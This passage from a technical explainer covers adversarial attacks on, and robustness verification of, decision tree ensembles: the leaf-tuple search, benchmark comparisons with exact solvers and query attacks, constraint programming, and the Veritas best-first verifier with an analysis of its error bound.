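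In the stuck example, this number is 2. For a real model, it is only an estimate, because there may be a better order than the 200 tried. Even with a wider neighbourhood, the attack might take a different route, because it always chooses the closest tuple.

One peer reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper saw neighbourhood size as the main choice in the method, which trades off speed against finding the minimum. The reviewer also asked whether the attack depends on how the trees are built, since different trees can compute the same function.

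Suppose a single tree replaces trees A and B and returns the sum of their outputs. The model gives every input the same score as before, but the pair A3 and B1 is now one leaf of the merged tree. The attack can move to that leaf in one step, so it no longer gets stuck at (8, 2). If all the trees were merged into one, every region would be a neighbour of every other and the attack would find the exact minimum in one step, but the merged tree could have an enormous number of leaves.

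### Random starts and binary search

Since the result depends on the starting point, the attack runs from 20 random starts and returns the closest adversarial example it finds. To create each start, it adds standard normal noise to every feature of the victim, redrawing the noise until the prediction flips. The published pseudocode sets no limit on the number of draws.

These changes are large for features scaled to the range 0 to 1. Pigmans (2024) notes in *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles* that about 31% of the random numbers have an absolute value larger than the feature's whole range.

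A binary search then moves the start closer to the victim. It tests the midpoint of the line between them, keeps the half whose ends have different classes, and repeats. This finds a point where the prediction flips, although the line may also cross into the other class closer to the victim.

In the run from (9, 7), the binary search alone would have found the best region, because the line from (2, 2) to (9, 7) enters the positive class there, just past (3.4, 3). The attack would start with the tuple (A3, B1, C1) and a distance of 1.41, and stop at once because no neighbour is better.

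The binary search doesn't always help. The line from the victim to (9, 1) enters the positive class only when x1 passes 8, and the attack then gets stuck at a distance of 6.

Using several random starts makes this much less likely to affect the final answer. Suppose both features in the example range from 0 to 10 and the attacker rescales them to 0 to 1. About 44% of the random starts that flip the prediction then lead to the dead end, and the rest lead to the minimum. All 20 starts would lead to the dead end in fewer than one in ten million attacks.

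On a large model, the share of starts that reach the minimum can be far smaller. Pigmans found that adding more random starts kept improving the results on nearly every dataset. He also tried choosing the starts differently, with little success:

- **Smaller random changes.** With a standard deviation of 0.2, the attack found no start at all for some victims. The average distance seemed to improve, but only because the victims it missed tended to be the ones with distant adversarial examples.
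- **Fixed directions.** Shifting every feature up together, or every feature down, was worse than two random starts on the two larger datasets that he examined most closely. It did well on a small breast-cancer model, but that advantage disappeared when he reversed the direction of three features.
- **Every combination of up and down.** The breast-cancer data have ten features, which gives 1,024 combinations. Using all of them was worse than 50 random starts.

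Pigmans suggests that fixed directions do badly because they change every feature by a large amount, while a random draw usually leaves some features close to the victim's values. The attack then has fewer leaves to change back.

### Repeated thresholds

The method so far assumes that no two trees split the same feature at the same value. This assumption often fails for real models, especially on images, where a pixel has only 256 possible values.

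Suppose two trees both split x1 at 5, and the current point is just above 5. Moving x1 to 5 or below changes the leaf in both trees. A tuple that changes only one of these leaves is invalid, because it requires x1 to be on both sides of 5. An attack that changes one leaf at a time therefore can't cross the threshold, even if the inputs on the other side are adversarial and closer to the victim.

Zhang and colleagues fix this by letting several trees change in one move, provided the same threshold causes all the changes. Theorem 3 still applies to leaves the attack can reach by changing one tree, but not to leaves that appear only in these joint moves.

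Binary features are the extreme case because all the trees that test one split it at the same point, so flipping it can change the leaf in all of them. Without joint moves, the attack could flip a feature only if exactly one tree's current leaf depended on it.

### Ties, early stopping and noise

Under L∞, many neighbours have the same distance. For example, if two features have each changed by 5, restoring one leaves the largest change at 5. L1 can also produce ties, particularly when thresholds lie on a regular grid, as pixel values do. The attack breaks ties by L2 distance, which favours the tuple that restores the feature.

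This rule does not help in the example where the attack gets stuck. Under L∞, the points just past (8, 2) and (8, 3) are both 6 away from the victim. From the second point, the attack could reach the minimum in the next step, but the tie-break selects the first because its L2 distance is slightly smaller.

Pigmans also reports that parts of the published code are designed around L∞ and check afterwards that the result is valid under L2. Anyone using another distance should therefore read the code as well as the pseudocode.

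Early stopping saves time in the first iterations, when many moves would improve the result and finding the best one matters less. The attack sorts the features by how far their current values are from the victim's, largest first. It searches the trees that block the first feature and, if it finds a closer adversarial tuple, moves there without searching the rest. In the run from (9, 7), it would search only tree B in the first iteration and only tree C in the second, and make the same moves. When the first feature gives no improvement, the search continues through the others, so the attack still checks all the bound trees before it ends.

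Once no neighbour is better, the attack tries random noise. In each trial, every feature has a 10% chance of moving to a nearby random value. If one of up to 300 trials produces a closer adversarial example, the attack continues from there.

To escape from (8, 2), a trial has to change both features. One trial in 100 does this on average, so there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 trials changes both. The new values must also land in the right region, and the chance of that depends on how far the noise reaches.

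For models with more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues count only the trees for the victim's class and the starting point's class. This is enough to guarantee a flip, because the model cannot predict the victim's class if the starting point's class scores higher. But the closest adversarial example may belong to a third class. The attack can then find it only by chance or from another random start, which is another reason to use several starts.

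## Leaf-tuple search measured against the exact solver

To see how close the leaf-tuple attack comes to the true minimum, Zhang and colleagues ran it alongside the MILP solver of Kantchelian and colleagues. They attacked standard boosted models on nine public datasets, and random forests on the same nine. They also attacked boosted models trained to resist attacks, on these datasets and on a tenth from a Bosch production line. The standard boosted models have between 4 and 1,000 trees. (The MNIST model has 2,000 in all, 200 for each digit, but an attack uses only the 400 that score two of the digits.)

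Every method ran on 20 processor threads. On the standard boosted models, the attack's L∞ and L2 results are averaged over 500 test inputs, or over the whole test set if it is smaller. The exact solver's results are averaged over the same inputs where possible, but over only 50 on the slowest models. Under L1, the results for both methods are averaged over 50 inputs.

The table gives the optimality ratio under each distance, in order of the L∞ ratio. The times are per input under L∞.

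| Dataset | Trees | L∞ ratio | Attack time | Solver time | L2 ratio | L1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 300 | 1.00 | 0.036 s | 52 min | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| diabetes | 20 | 1.05 | 0.002 s | 0.08 s | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| breast-cancer | 4 | 1.06 | 0.001 s | 0.01 s | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| ijcnn | 60 | 1.06 | 0.007 s | 6.6 s | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| covtype | 160 | 1.14 | 0.038 s | 10 min | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| webspam | 100 | 1.25 | 0.051 s | 28 s | 1.00 | 1.50 |
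| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 1,000 | 1.49 | 0.222 s | 29 s | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| MNIST | 400 | 2.07 | 0.237 s | 375 s | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 2.15 | 0.370 s | 15 min | 1.49 | 1.44 |

The three image models, with 784 features each, have the highest L∞ ratios, but the changes to the images are still small. On MNIST, the attack's largest change to a pixel averages about seven of the 256 grey levels, when fewer than four would be enough.

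The attack's speedup over the exact solver depends heavily on the distance used. On MNIST, the solver takes 375 seconds under L∞ but only 32.5 under L2, while the attack takes about a quarter of a second under either, so the speedup falls from about 1,600-fold to 134-fold. The attack is at least a thousand times faster than the solver on four of the nine datasets under L∞, but only on covtype and HIGGS under L2 or L1.

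### Robustly trained models and random forests

The next table gives the ratios for the other two groups of models. The forest averages cover 100 inputs.

| Dataset | Robust, L∞ | Robust, L2 | Forest, L∞ | Forest, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| diabetes | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| covtype | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
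| MNIST | 1.07 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| HIGGS | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| webspam | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ijcnn | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| bosch | 1.43 | 1.21 | not tested | not tested |

On MNIST, the L∞ ratio falls from 2.07 for the standard model to 1.07 for the robust one, even though the attack overshoots the minimum by slightly more on the robust model (0.020) than on the standard one (0.015). The ratio improves because robust training raises the minimum about twentyfold, so a similar error is a much smaller share of it. Under L1, the MNIST ratio worsens from 1.65 to 2.33.

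Robust training also slows the solver on the image models. The solver's time under L∞ rises from 375 seconds to 20 minutes on MNIST and from 15 to 74 minutes on Fashion-MNIST, while the attack's time hardly changes. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), the training method can make exact verification faster or slower because the splits it selects affect the space that an exact solver has to search.

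The attack does best on forests, where its average under L2 matches the exact average to the printed precision on six of the nine datasets. But the solver is also fast on forests, never averaging more than 72 seconds. On the 1,000-tree forest for MNIST 2 against 6, the solver takes 0.071 seconds under L2 and the attack takes 0.045, so there is little reason to accept an approximate answer. The trees in a forest are all trained for the same task, so they may be similar enough that one change pushes many of them the same way. That would help both methods, but the experiments do not test this.

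### Compared with attacks that only query the model

Zhang and colleagues also ran three attacks that ignore the tree structure. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT see only the predicted class. Cube sees the model's score and makes random changes to a few features at a time. These are the results for the standard MNIST model:

| Attack | L∞ ratio | L2 ratio | Time under L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf-tuple | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.24 s |
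| Cube | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.4 s |
| HopSkipJump | 8.4 | 34 | 28.7 s |
| Sign-OPT | 13.9 | 28 | 3.7 s |

The L2 comparison is a little unfair to Cube, because Cube optimises only L∞ and Zhang and colleagues measured the L2 distance of the examples it returned. HopSkipJump's running time is erratic. It took only 1.7 seconds on the robust MNIST model, and the paper's text gives 1.8 seconds for the standard one.

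The advantage is much smaller on models with few features. On the diabetes data, the three attacks have L∞ ratios of 1.4 to 1.5, compared with 1.05 for the leaf-tuple attack. On the robust breast-cancer model, Sign-OPT does slightly better than the leaf-tuple attack, averaging 0.403 against 0.404. The paper's introduction says the leaf-tuple attack is 3 to 72 times faster than such attacks on all datasets "while achieving a smaller distortion", which is true apart from exceptions as small as this one.

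The set-up could have favoured the leaf-tuple attack in two ways. First, it and Cube had 20 starting points, while HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT had one. Zhang and colleagues checked this on four datasets by giving all four attacks between 1 and 40 starts. More starts helped every attack but took proportionally more time. The leaf-tuple attack still found small changes with only a few starts, sometimes orders of magnitude faster than the others.

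The other is programming language, since all three query attacks call XGBoost's fast C++ code to run the model but are otherwise written in Python. On Fashion-MNIST, HopSkipJump spends 57% of its 1.81 seconds inside XGBoost. If the remaining code took no time, HopSkipJump would take about 1.04 seconds, nearly three times as long as the leaf-tuple attack. By the same calculation, Sign-OPT and Cube would be about nine and eleven times slower than the leaf-tuple attack.

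### Why the search is so fast

The leaf-tuple attack moves to a nearby tuple by changing one leaf at a time, so its speed depends on how many neighbours it has to check and how many moves it makes. Zhang and colleagues counted both on the standard boosted models:

| Dataset | Moves per search | Trees searched per move | Neighbours per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| HIGGS | 107 | 14 | 24 |
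| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 122 | 374 | 257 |
| MNIST | 159 | 125 | 368 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 237 | 149 | 717 |

The MNIST model allows up to 102,000 single-leaf changes, but on average only 368 of them are both valid and in a tree where a change could bring the input closer.

Updating the distance for one neighbour takes at most eight operations on this model, one for each level of the tree, so updating 368 neighbours takes about 2,900. A model query takes up to 3,200 comparisons (400 trees times eight levels), so a move takes roughly as much computation as one query. A whole search from one starting point takes about as much computation as 160 queries, while Sign-OPT uses 200 queries for a single iteration.

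The largest speedup in the experiments is on HIGGS. Its model has 300 trees but only 28 features, which limits how many trees can block the input at once. The attack checks just 24 neighbours per move. The exact solver must prove that no combination of leaves across all 300 trees is closer, which takes 52 minutes.

### Smaller steps, larger steps and random noise

The search could also take smaller steps, changing one feature at a time, or try every leaf of every tree. Zhang and colleagues compared all three on the standard boosted models under L2. For this comparison, they switched off the random noise that the full attack tries once no neighbour is better. Adding the full attack and the exact minimum from their main results shows what each part contributes:

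| Search | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | HIGGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.229 in 0.07 s | 0.181 in 0.06 s | 0.011 in 0.02 s |
| One leaf at a time, no noise | 0.108 in 0.11 s | 0.096 in 0.22 s | 0.009 in 0.03 s |
| Every leaf, no noise | 0.081 in 2.4 s | 0.080 in 3.9 s | 0.008 in 3.2 s |
| One leaf at a time, with noise | 0.072 in 0.24 s | 0.073 in 0.40 s | 0.008 in 0.04 s |
| Exact minimum | 0.043 in 33 s | 0.049 in 49 s | 0.007 in 13 min |

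Changing one feature at a time is the fastest method, but the distances it finds are about twice those of the leaf-tuple search on the two image models, though only 22% larger on HIGGS.

The leaf-tuple search gives distances 33% larger than trying every leaf on MNIST and 20% larger on Fashion-MNIST. Trying every leaf finds closer adversarial examples because moving the input into a new leaf can also carry it across thresholds in other trees, so one step can change which leaf it reaches in several trees. But it takes 23 times as long on MNIST, 18 times as long on Fashion-MNIST and about 100 times as long on HIGGS.

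Adding noise achieves this improvement in much less time. It reduces the average distance by a third on MNIST and by about a quarter on Fashion-MNIST, while roughly doubling the time. With noise, the leaf-tuple attack beats the noiseless search over every leaf on both image models and takes about a tenth of the time. Without noise, the attack's L2 ratio on MNIST would be 2.5 instead of 1.7. Anyone who implements the attack without noise will probably get clearly worse results than the published ones.

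### How far the result is from the best leaf tuple

Zhang and colleagues compared the attack's tuple with the solver's by counting the trees in which the two have different leaves. They did this before and after the search, again without noise. They also estimated how many leaves would have to change together in the hardest step of moving from the attack's tuple to the solver's.

| Dataset | Trees | Different leaves at the start (median) | Different leaves at the end (median) | Leaves that must change together (median) | Leaves that must change together (maximum) |
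|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ijcnn | 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| webspam | 100 | 56 | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| covtype | 160 | 23 | 9 | 6 | 65 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 62 | 23 | 8 | 121 |
| MNIST | 400 | 115 | 33 | 7 | 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 174 | 56 | 10 | 18 |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 1,000 | 490 | 172 | 36 | 64 |

"At the start" means after the initial binary search. On the diabetes model, the median at the end is 0, so the attack finds the exact solution for at least half of the inputs.

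The number of leaves that differ from the solver's is a poor predictor of how much larger than necessary the change is. Two tuples can share few leaves and still lie almost equally close to the victim. On HIGGS, a typical result differs from the solver's in 23 trees, but the average distance is only 0 to 23% above the minimum, depending on the norm. On MNIST, a similar share of the leaves differs, but the average distance is 65 to 107% above the minimum.

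Zhang and colleagues take the median of 8 on HIGGS to suggest that a search that could change eight trees at once would probably reach the exact minimum for half of the inputs, in about three more moves. Such a search would take too much computation, because there are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose eight trees out of 300, before choosing any leaves. Restricting the search to bound trees removes only some of these choices, because seven of the eight can be any tree. A practical version would need a way to guess which groups of trees to change together.

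### How much the ratios can be trusted

The different sample sizes can noticeably change the ratio between the attack's distance and the solver's. On the robust ijcnn model, the attack's average L2 distance is 0.030 over 5,000 inputs and the solver's is 0.025 over 1,000, a ratio of 1.20. Zhang and colleagues also report a run in which both averages cover 500 inputs, and the distances are 0.048 and 0.046, a ratio of 1.04. Most of the apparent error in the first comparison therefore comes from averaging over different inputs. The two runs agree much more closely on the other large models. For example, the L2 ratios for the robust MNIST model are 1.39 and 1.42.

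Rounding makes the ratios imprecise where the distances are tiny. On HIGGS, both L∞ averages are printed as 0.004, which gives a ratio of 1.00, but the true ratio could be as high as about 1.29. On webspam, 0.001 divided by 0.0008 gives the published 1.25, but the true ratio could be as high as 2. Rounding affects the MNIST ratio less, since it could only put it between 1.97 and 2.19.

An average can also hide individual inputs on which the attack does badly. On HIGGS, half of the inputs need at most eight leaves to change together, but one needs 121. Pigmans, who studied how starting points affect such attacks, found large differences between victims: in every dataset, the attacks always reached the best result on some victims, while on others the result varied with the starting point. This variation matters more than the average when judging the robustness of a single input, such as a loan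 application.

When the exact solver is too slow to use at all, a user has only the attack's upper bound and a verifier's lower bound. Which of the two is closer to the truth depends on the distance, as the averages for the standard Fashion-MNIST model show:

| Distance | Verifier's lower bound | Exact minimum | Attack's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| L1 | 0.013 | 0.181 | 0.260 |

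Under L∞, the verifier's bound is almost exact and the attack's estimate is less accurate. Under L1, the verifier's bound is 14 times too small, and the attack's estimate is much closer. Without the exact solver, a user would know only that the L1 minimum lies within a 20-fold range. On this model, the verifier takes about seven seconds per input and the attack takes less than half a second.

### Later attacks and faster exact solvers

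Later work has mostly compared other methods with each other. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (Castiglione, Ding and colleagues, 2022) smooths the splits and follows the gradient, as FOCUS does. A temperature setting controls how closely the smooth model follows the original. Too low a temperature leaves the surface nearly flat between steps, which makes the gradient useless, while too high a temperature makes the smooth model too different from the original.

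The method adds noise to one feature at a time to keep the search from getting stuck. To save time, it can sample a single path through each tree instead of following every path. Castiglione and colleagues argue that exact methods are impractical when ensembles have hundreds of trees and thousands of features and there are millions of inputs to test. But they compared their method only with random changes and two black-box attacks, so their results do not show whether smoothing beats leaf-tuple search.

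Exact solvers have changed more. The 2020 experiments used a direct implementation of Kantchelian and colleagues' formulation with the commercial solver Gurobi. Parmentier and Vidal (2021) introduced OCEAN, a different MILP formulation, in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*. They report that it needs orders of magnitude less computation than earlier mathematical programming methods and finds optimal answers within seconds.

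Constraint programming is faster still on most models. In the version by Khouna and colleagues, the solver does not handle a feature's value directly. It stores only which interval between thresholds the value is in, and looks up the cost of moving there. In the three-tree example, with the victim at (2, 2), the L1 costs are:

| Interval | Cost for x1 | Cost for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (the victim's) | 0 | 0 |
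| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Highest | 6 | 4 |

Suppose the solver has already found the flip just past (3, 6), at a cost of 5. It can then rule out most of the other options by deduction:

1. The highest interval for x1 costs 6, so no better solution uses it. This rules out leaf B2, and tree B must contribute −0.5.
2. Tree C contributes at most +0.5, so trees B and C together contribute at most 0. Tree A therefore has to be positive, which is possible only in leaf A3.
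3. A3 requires both features to leave their lowest intervals, which costs at least 2.
4. The middle intervals cost exactly 2 and give a score of +1, so this is the optimum.

On a real model, the solver alternates between deductions like these and trial choices.

Khouna and colleagues timed both solvers on soft-voting forests of 100 trees, each up to five levels deep. Across ten datasets, the median time per input, including the time to build the optimisation model, was 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for constraint programming and 5.8 to 62 seconds for OCEAN. Constraint programming also found good answers earlier in the run, so stopping it after a second or two is another way to get an approximate attack, with a bound on its error.

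For many queries on the same forest, the index of boxes in counterfactual maps is faster than either solver. With forests of the same size on five datasets, Khouna and colleagues measured averages of 1 to 45 milliseconds per exact answer, after up to nine minutes of preparation, compared with 0.6 to 43 seconds for OCEAN. The leaf-tuple attack averaged 1 to 84 milliseconds on the forests in the 2020 experiments, so it may be no faster than the index on forests of 100 shallow trees once the index is built.

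Times from different studies are hard to compare, however. On the COMPAS data, OCEAN takes 0.6 seconds per query in the work on counterfactual maps and a median of 12 seconds in the solver comparison. The second figure includes building the model for every query, and the two studies also differ in hardware, solver settings and data preparation. The same problem arises with the forests from 2020, where the older MILP formulation solved a 400-tree MNIST forest under L2 in 4.6 seconds, faster than the newer OCEAN on any of the ten smaller forests in the 2026 comparison.

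Neither 2026 study includes the leaf-tuple attack or covers the cases where the attack's time advantage was largest and its answers were worst. The solver comparison tests L0, L1 and L2 but not L∞. Its datasets have at most 59 features after encoding, and those in the work on counterfactual maps have at most 23. The image models on which the attack's L∞ changes are about twice as large as necessary have 784. On published evidence, a user who wants the L∞ minimum for a large boosted image model still has to choose between a change about twice the minimum, found in a fraction of a second, and an exact answer that takes several minutes or more.

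## Best-first search with a bound on the error: Veritas

The leaf-tuple attack returns an adversarial example but no lower bound on the distance, so a user can't tell whether a much closer example exists. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) describes Veritas, a search that can find an adversarial example and can also prove that none exists within a given distance.

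Veritas turns the minimal-distance problem round. It fixes a distance budget δ and looks for the input within that budget that scores highest for the other class. For a victim x with a negative score, the problem is to

maximise f(x′) over all inputs x′, subject to d(x, x′) < δ.

If the maximum is positive, the input that reaches it is an adversarial example. If the maximum is negative, no adversarial example exists within the budget. For a victim with a positive score, Veritas searches for the minimum score instead.

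### Building a leaf tuple one tree at a time

The leaf-tuple attack always holds a complete tuple and swaps its leaves. Veritas starts with an empty tuple and adds one leaf per tree, in a fixed order. It keeps a list of partial tuples and repeats these steps:

1. Take the partial tuple with the highest estimate off the list.
2. If it already has a leaf from every tree, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise, go to the next tree and find the leaves whose boxes overlap the region that the tuple's leaves share.
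4. Add each of these leaves to a copy of the tuple, and put the copies on the list.

Under L∞, the points within the budget form a box around the victim, so before the search begins, Veritas discards every leaf whose box does not overlap this one.

The estimate for a partial tuple s is g(s) + h(s), where g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. h(s) is the sum, over the remaining trees, of the highest value among each tree's leaves that still overlap the tuple's region.

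This estimate is never lower than the best score that s can lead to. In each remaining tree, any completion of s must use a leaf that overlaps the region, and the value of that leaf is at most the highest value among all such leaves. The estimate can be too high because the best leaves of two remaining trees may not overlap each other.

A completed search is therefore exact. When a complete tuple reaches the top of the list, no trees remain, so its estimate is its actual score. No other tuple on the list has a higher estimate, so nothing built from one can score higher. The list covers every valid tuple not yet examined, because each step replaces a partial tuple with all its valid extensions.

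This search method is called A*, and people usually use it to find shortest routes. Route planners often have to keep a record of the places they have visited, because several routes can lead to the same place. Veritas doesn't need one because it goes through the trees in a fixed order, so only one sequence of choices leads to each tuple.

### Two budgets on the three-tree example

With the victim at (2, 2) and an L∞ budget of 1.5, both features must stay between 0.5 and 3.5. Leaves B2 and C2 are out of reach, but all three leaves of tree A remain. The search goes through these tuples:

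| Partial tuple | Score so far | Best still reachable | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | +2 − 0.5 − 0.5 | +1 |
| A1 | −1 | −0.5 − 0.5 | −2 |
| A2 | −1 | −0.5 − 0.5 | −2 |
| A3 | +2 | −0.5 − 0.5 | +1 |
| A3, B1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| A3, B1, C1 | +1 | none | +1 |

The search returns (A3, B1, C1) with a score of +1. Every input with both features between 3 and 3.5 reaches these leaves and flips the prediction.

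With a budget of 0.5, only leaves A1, B1 and C1 are reachable. Before Veritas chooses any leaf, the estimate for the empty tuple is −2, which proves that no adversarial example exists within this budget.

In both runs the first estimate is exactly right. With a budget of one changed feature, the first estimate is too high and the search corrects it. With A3 unreachable, that estimate is +1.5, the same unattainable total that the simple verifier gave for this budget. Choosing A1 rules out B2 and lowers the estimate to −1, while choosing A2 rules out C2 and lowers it to +0.5. The search continues from A2 and ends at (A2, B2, C1), which scores +0.5 and changes only x1.

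### From the highest score to the smallest change

A single run determines whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, but the example it returns may be much farther away than necessary. With an L∞ budget of 4.5, the highest score within the budget is +2, at a point just past (3, 6). That point is 4 away from the victim, although a point only 1 away also flips the prediction.

To find the minimal distance, Veritas runs repeatedly and halves the range of budgets each time. Suppose the minimal distance in the three-tree example is known to be at most 8:

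| Budget | Highest score | Adversarial example? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | yes | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | +1 | yes | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | −2 | no | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | +1 | yes | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | +1 | yes | 1 to 1.25 |

After ten runs, the number that Chen and colleagues also use in their verifier, the range is less than 0.01 wide.

An attacker can shorten this process by measuring the distance to each example found. The example found with a budget of 4.5 is at a distance of 4, so the next budget can start from 4. That example would also be a good starting point for the leaf-tuple attack, which moves from just past (3, 6) to the minimum in one step.

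On a large model, some runs time out without an answer. The highest estimate on Veritas's list is still an upper limit on the score. If that limit is negative, the budget is safe. If it is positive, an adversarial example may exist, and the binary search continues with a smaller budget. The largest budget proved safe is a lower bound on the minimal distance, and the distance to the closest adversarial example found is an upper bound.

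### Reaching complete tuples sooner

When the search ranks tuples by the full estimate, short tuples tend to rank above long ones, because each added leaf shrinks the shared region, which can lower the estimate but never raise it. With hundreds of trees, the search may therefore extend a huge number of short tuples before it completes a single tuple.

Veritas deals with this by giving less weight to the part of the estimate that is still a guess. It ranks partial tuples by

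g(s) + ε · h(s), with ε between 0 and 1.

If ε is 0.5, a leaf with a value of +2 counts as only +1 until the tuple includes it, when it counts fully. This moves long tuples up the ranking. After finding one complete tuple, Veritas raises ε and continues with the same list, so later answers tend to be better.

Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun introduced the idea in *ARA* for planning problems with little time to decide. Their planner finds a usable route quickly and then keeps improving it, with a limit at every stage on how much worse the route can be than the best one.

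The weighting favours long tuples only when the remaining leaf values are positive. With an ε of 0.5, a leaf worth −2 counts as −1 before the tuple includes it and as −2 afterwards, so adding it lowers the tuple's rank. In the run with a budget of 1.5, this ε gives A3 a rank of +1.5, (A3, B1) a rank of +1.25 and the complete tuple a rank of +1. The search still finds the answer at once only because the alternatives rank far lower.

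### Does the error bound hold?

Devos and colleagues state that if the weighted search returns a tuple with score v, the true maximum is at most v/ε. For example, if the search returned a score of +3 with ε = 0.5, no input within the budget would score above +6.

The three-tree example with a budget of 0.5 shows that this can't be true in general. The only tuple in reach scores −2, but with ε = 0.5 the formula puts the maximum at −4 or less, which is below the score the search found.

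Deriving the bound shows what is missing. Let M be the true maximum, and suppose the search returns a different tuple, with score v.

1. Some partial version s of the best tuple is still on the list.
2. The full estimate is never too low, so g(s) + h(s) ≥ M.
3. The search chose the returned tuple over s, so v ≥ g(s) + ε · h(s).
4. If g(s) is not negative, then g(s) ≥ ε · g(s), and so v ≥ ε · (g(s) + h(s)) ≥ ε · M.
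5. Dividing by ε gives M ≤ v/ε.

Step 4 fails when g(s) is negative. This doesn't happen in route planning, where g(s) is a sum of distances or times, but it can happen with boosted trees, because their leaves hold both positive and negative corrections.

The bound can also fail when the score found is positive. Take two trees that both split x1 at 5:

| | x1 ≤ 5 | x1 > 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | +1 | −5 |
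| Second tree | 0 | +10 |
| Sum | +1 | +5 |

With ε = 0.5, the left leaf of the first tree has a rank of 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and the right leaf has a rank of −5 + 0.5 × 10 = 0. The search follows the left leaf and returns a score of +1. The formula then gives an upper bound of +2 on the maximum, but the true maximum is +5.

Shifting the leaf values so that none are negative makes the bound correct. Adding 5 to both leaves of the first tree makes them +6 and 0, and subtracting 5 from the final sum leaves every prediction unchanged. The search now returns a shifted score of 6, so the shifted maximum is at most 12 and the true maximum is at most 12 − 5 = 7.

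The price is a weaker guarantee. If the shifts add up to c over all the trees, the corrected bound is

M ≤ v/ε + c · (1 − ε)/ε.

Suppose a model has 300 trees and the lowest leaf value in each is −0.1. Then c is 30, and with ε = 0.5 the upper bound on the maximum is v/ε + 30, which is too loose to determine whether the score can cross zero. Even with ε = 0.9, the extra term is 3.3.

Shifting also changes the order of the weighted search. Each tree's shift counts fully once the tuple includes a leaf from that tree and only partly before, so longer tuples move up in the ranking. The order of the unweighted search stays the same, because the shifts add the same total to every estimate.

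*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) mentions the same shift in a footnote to a different proof. The paper moves the subtracted amount into the model's base score, a constant added to every prediction. The bound on the weighted search requires the ranking to leave this constant out, because otherwise the partial scores start at −c and can be negative again.

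The 2024 work also describes a different rule for reaching complete tuples sooner. Veritas can choose the longest partial tuple whose full estimate is within ε of the highest one. If ε is a difference in score, the returned score is at most ε below the maximum, because the highest full estimate is never below the maximum. This argument also works for negative scores, without a shift.

The flaw in the original bound probably had little effect on the published results, because Devos and colleagues used the weighted search mainly to find complete tuples quickly. They preferred the upper limits from the unweighted search, which are always valid. In the example with two trees, the tuple left on the list has a full estimate of −5 + 10 = +5, which is the true maximum.

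### An attack can stop at the first positive score

For an attacker with a fixed budget, any complete tuple with a positive score gives an adversarial example. The search can therefore stop at the first one, even if its score is far from the maximum, so the error bound doesn't matter.

The same reasoning lets the attack discard any partial tuple whose full estimate is negative, because no completion of it can flip the prediction. In the run with a budget of 1.5, A1 and A2 both have estimates of −2, so the attack can drop them immediately. If the list becomes empty, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

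Cascioli and colleagues use Veritas in this way, with three possible outcomes: an adversarial example, a proof that none exists, or a timeout. After a timeout, it remains unknown whether an adversarial example exists. For example, if the best complete tuple so far scores −0.2 and the highest estimate on the list is +0.3, the maximum may lie on either side of zero.

### Tests on seven datasets

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the MILP solver and with the verifier of Chen and colleagues, which merges groups of trees instead of extending the most promising tuple. All the models are boosted ensembles with the tree counts and depths that Chen and colleagues had used. Devos and colleagues measured distance in L∞ and took each average over 100 to 900 inputs.

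The table gives each method's average lower bound as a percentage of the exact minimal distance, so 100% is perfect. For models with more than two classes, the number of trees is per class.

| Dataset | Trees | Depth | Exact solver | Graph merging | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 8 | 9.3 s | 90.0% in 2.8 s | 99.5% in 0.33 s |
| covtype | 80 | 8 | 37 s | 56.9% in 2.9 s | 99.2% in 0.51 s |
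| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.66 s | 91.7% in 0.07 s | 95.1% in 1.6 s |
| webspam | 100 | 8 | 36 s | 68.5% in 1.2 s | 94.7% in 1.3 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 8 | 85 s | 86.8% in 0.25 s | 90.8% in 6.5 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 8 | 44 min | 46.3% in 2.9 s | 88.1% in 1.5 s |
| MNIST | 200 | 8 | 30 s | 83.5% in 4.3 s | 85.5% in 2.2 s |

Veritas gives a better bound than graph merging on all seven datasets, although its lead on MNIST is only two percentage points. It is also faster than graph merging on four of the datasets. It is 13 to 1,828 times faster than the exact solver on six datasets but slower on the seventh, which is MNIST restricted to the digits 2 and 6. Devos and colleagues could not explain why the solver does so well on that 1,000-tree model.

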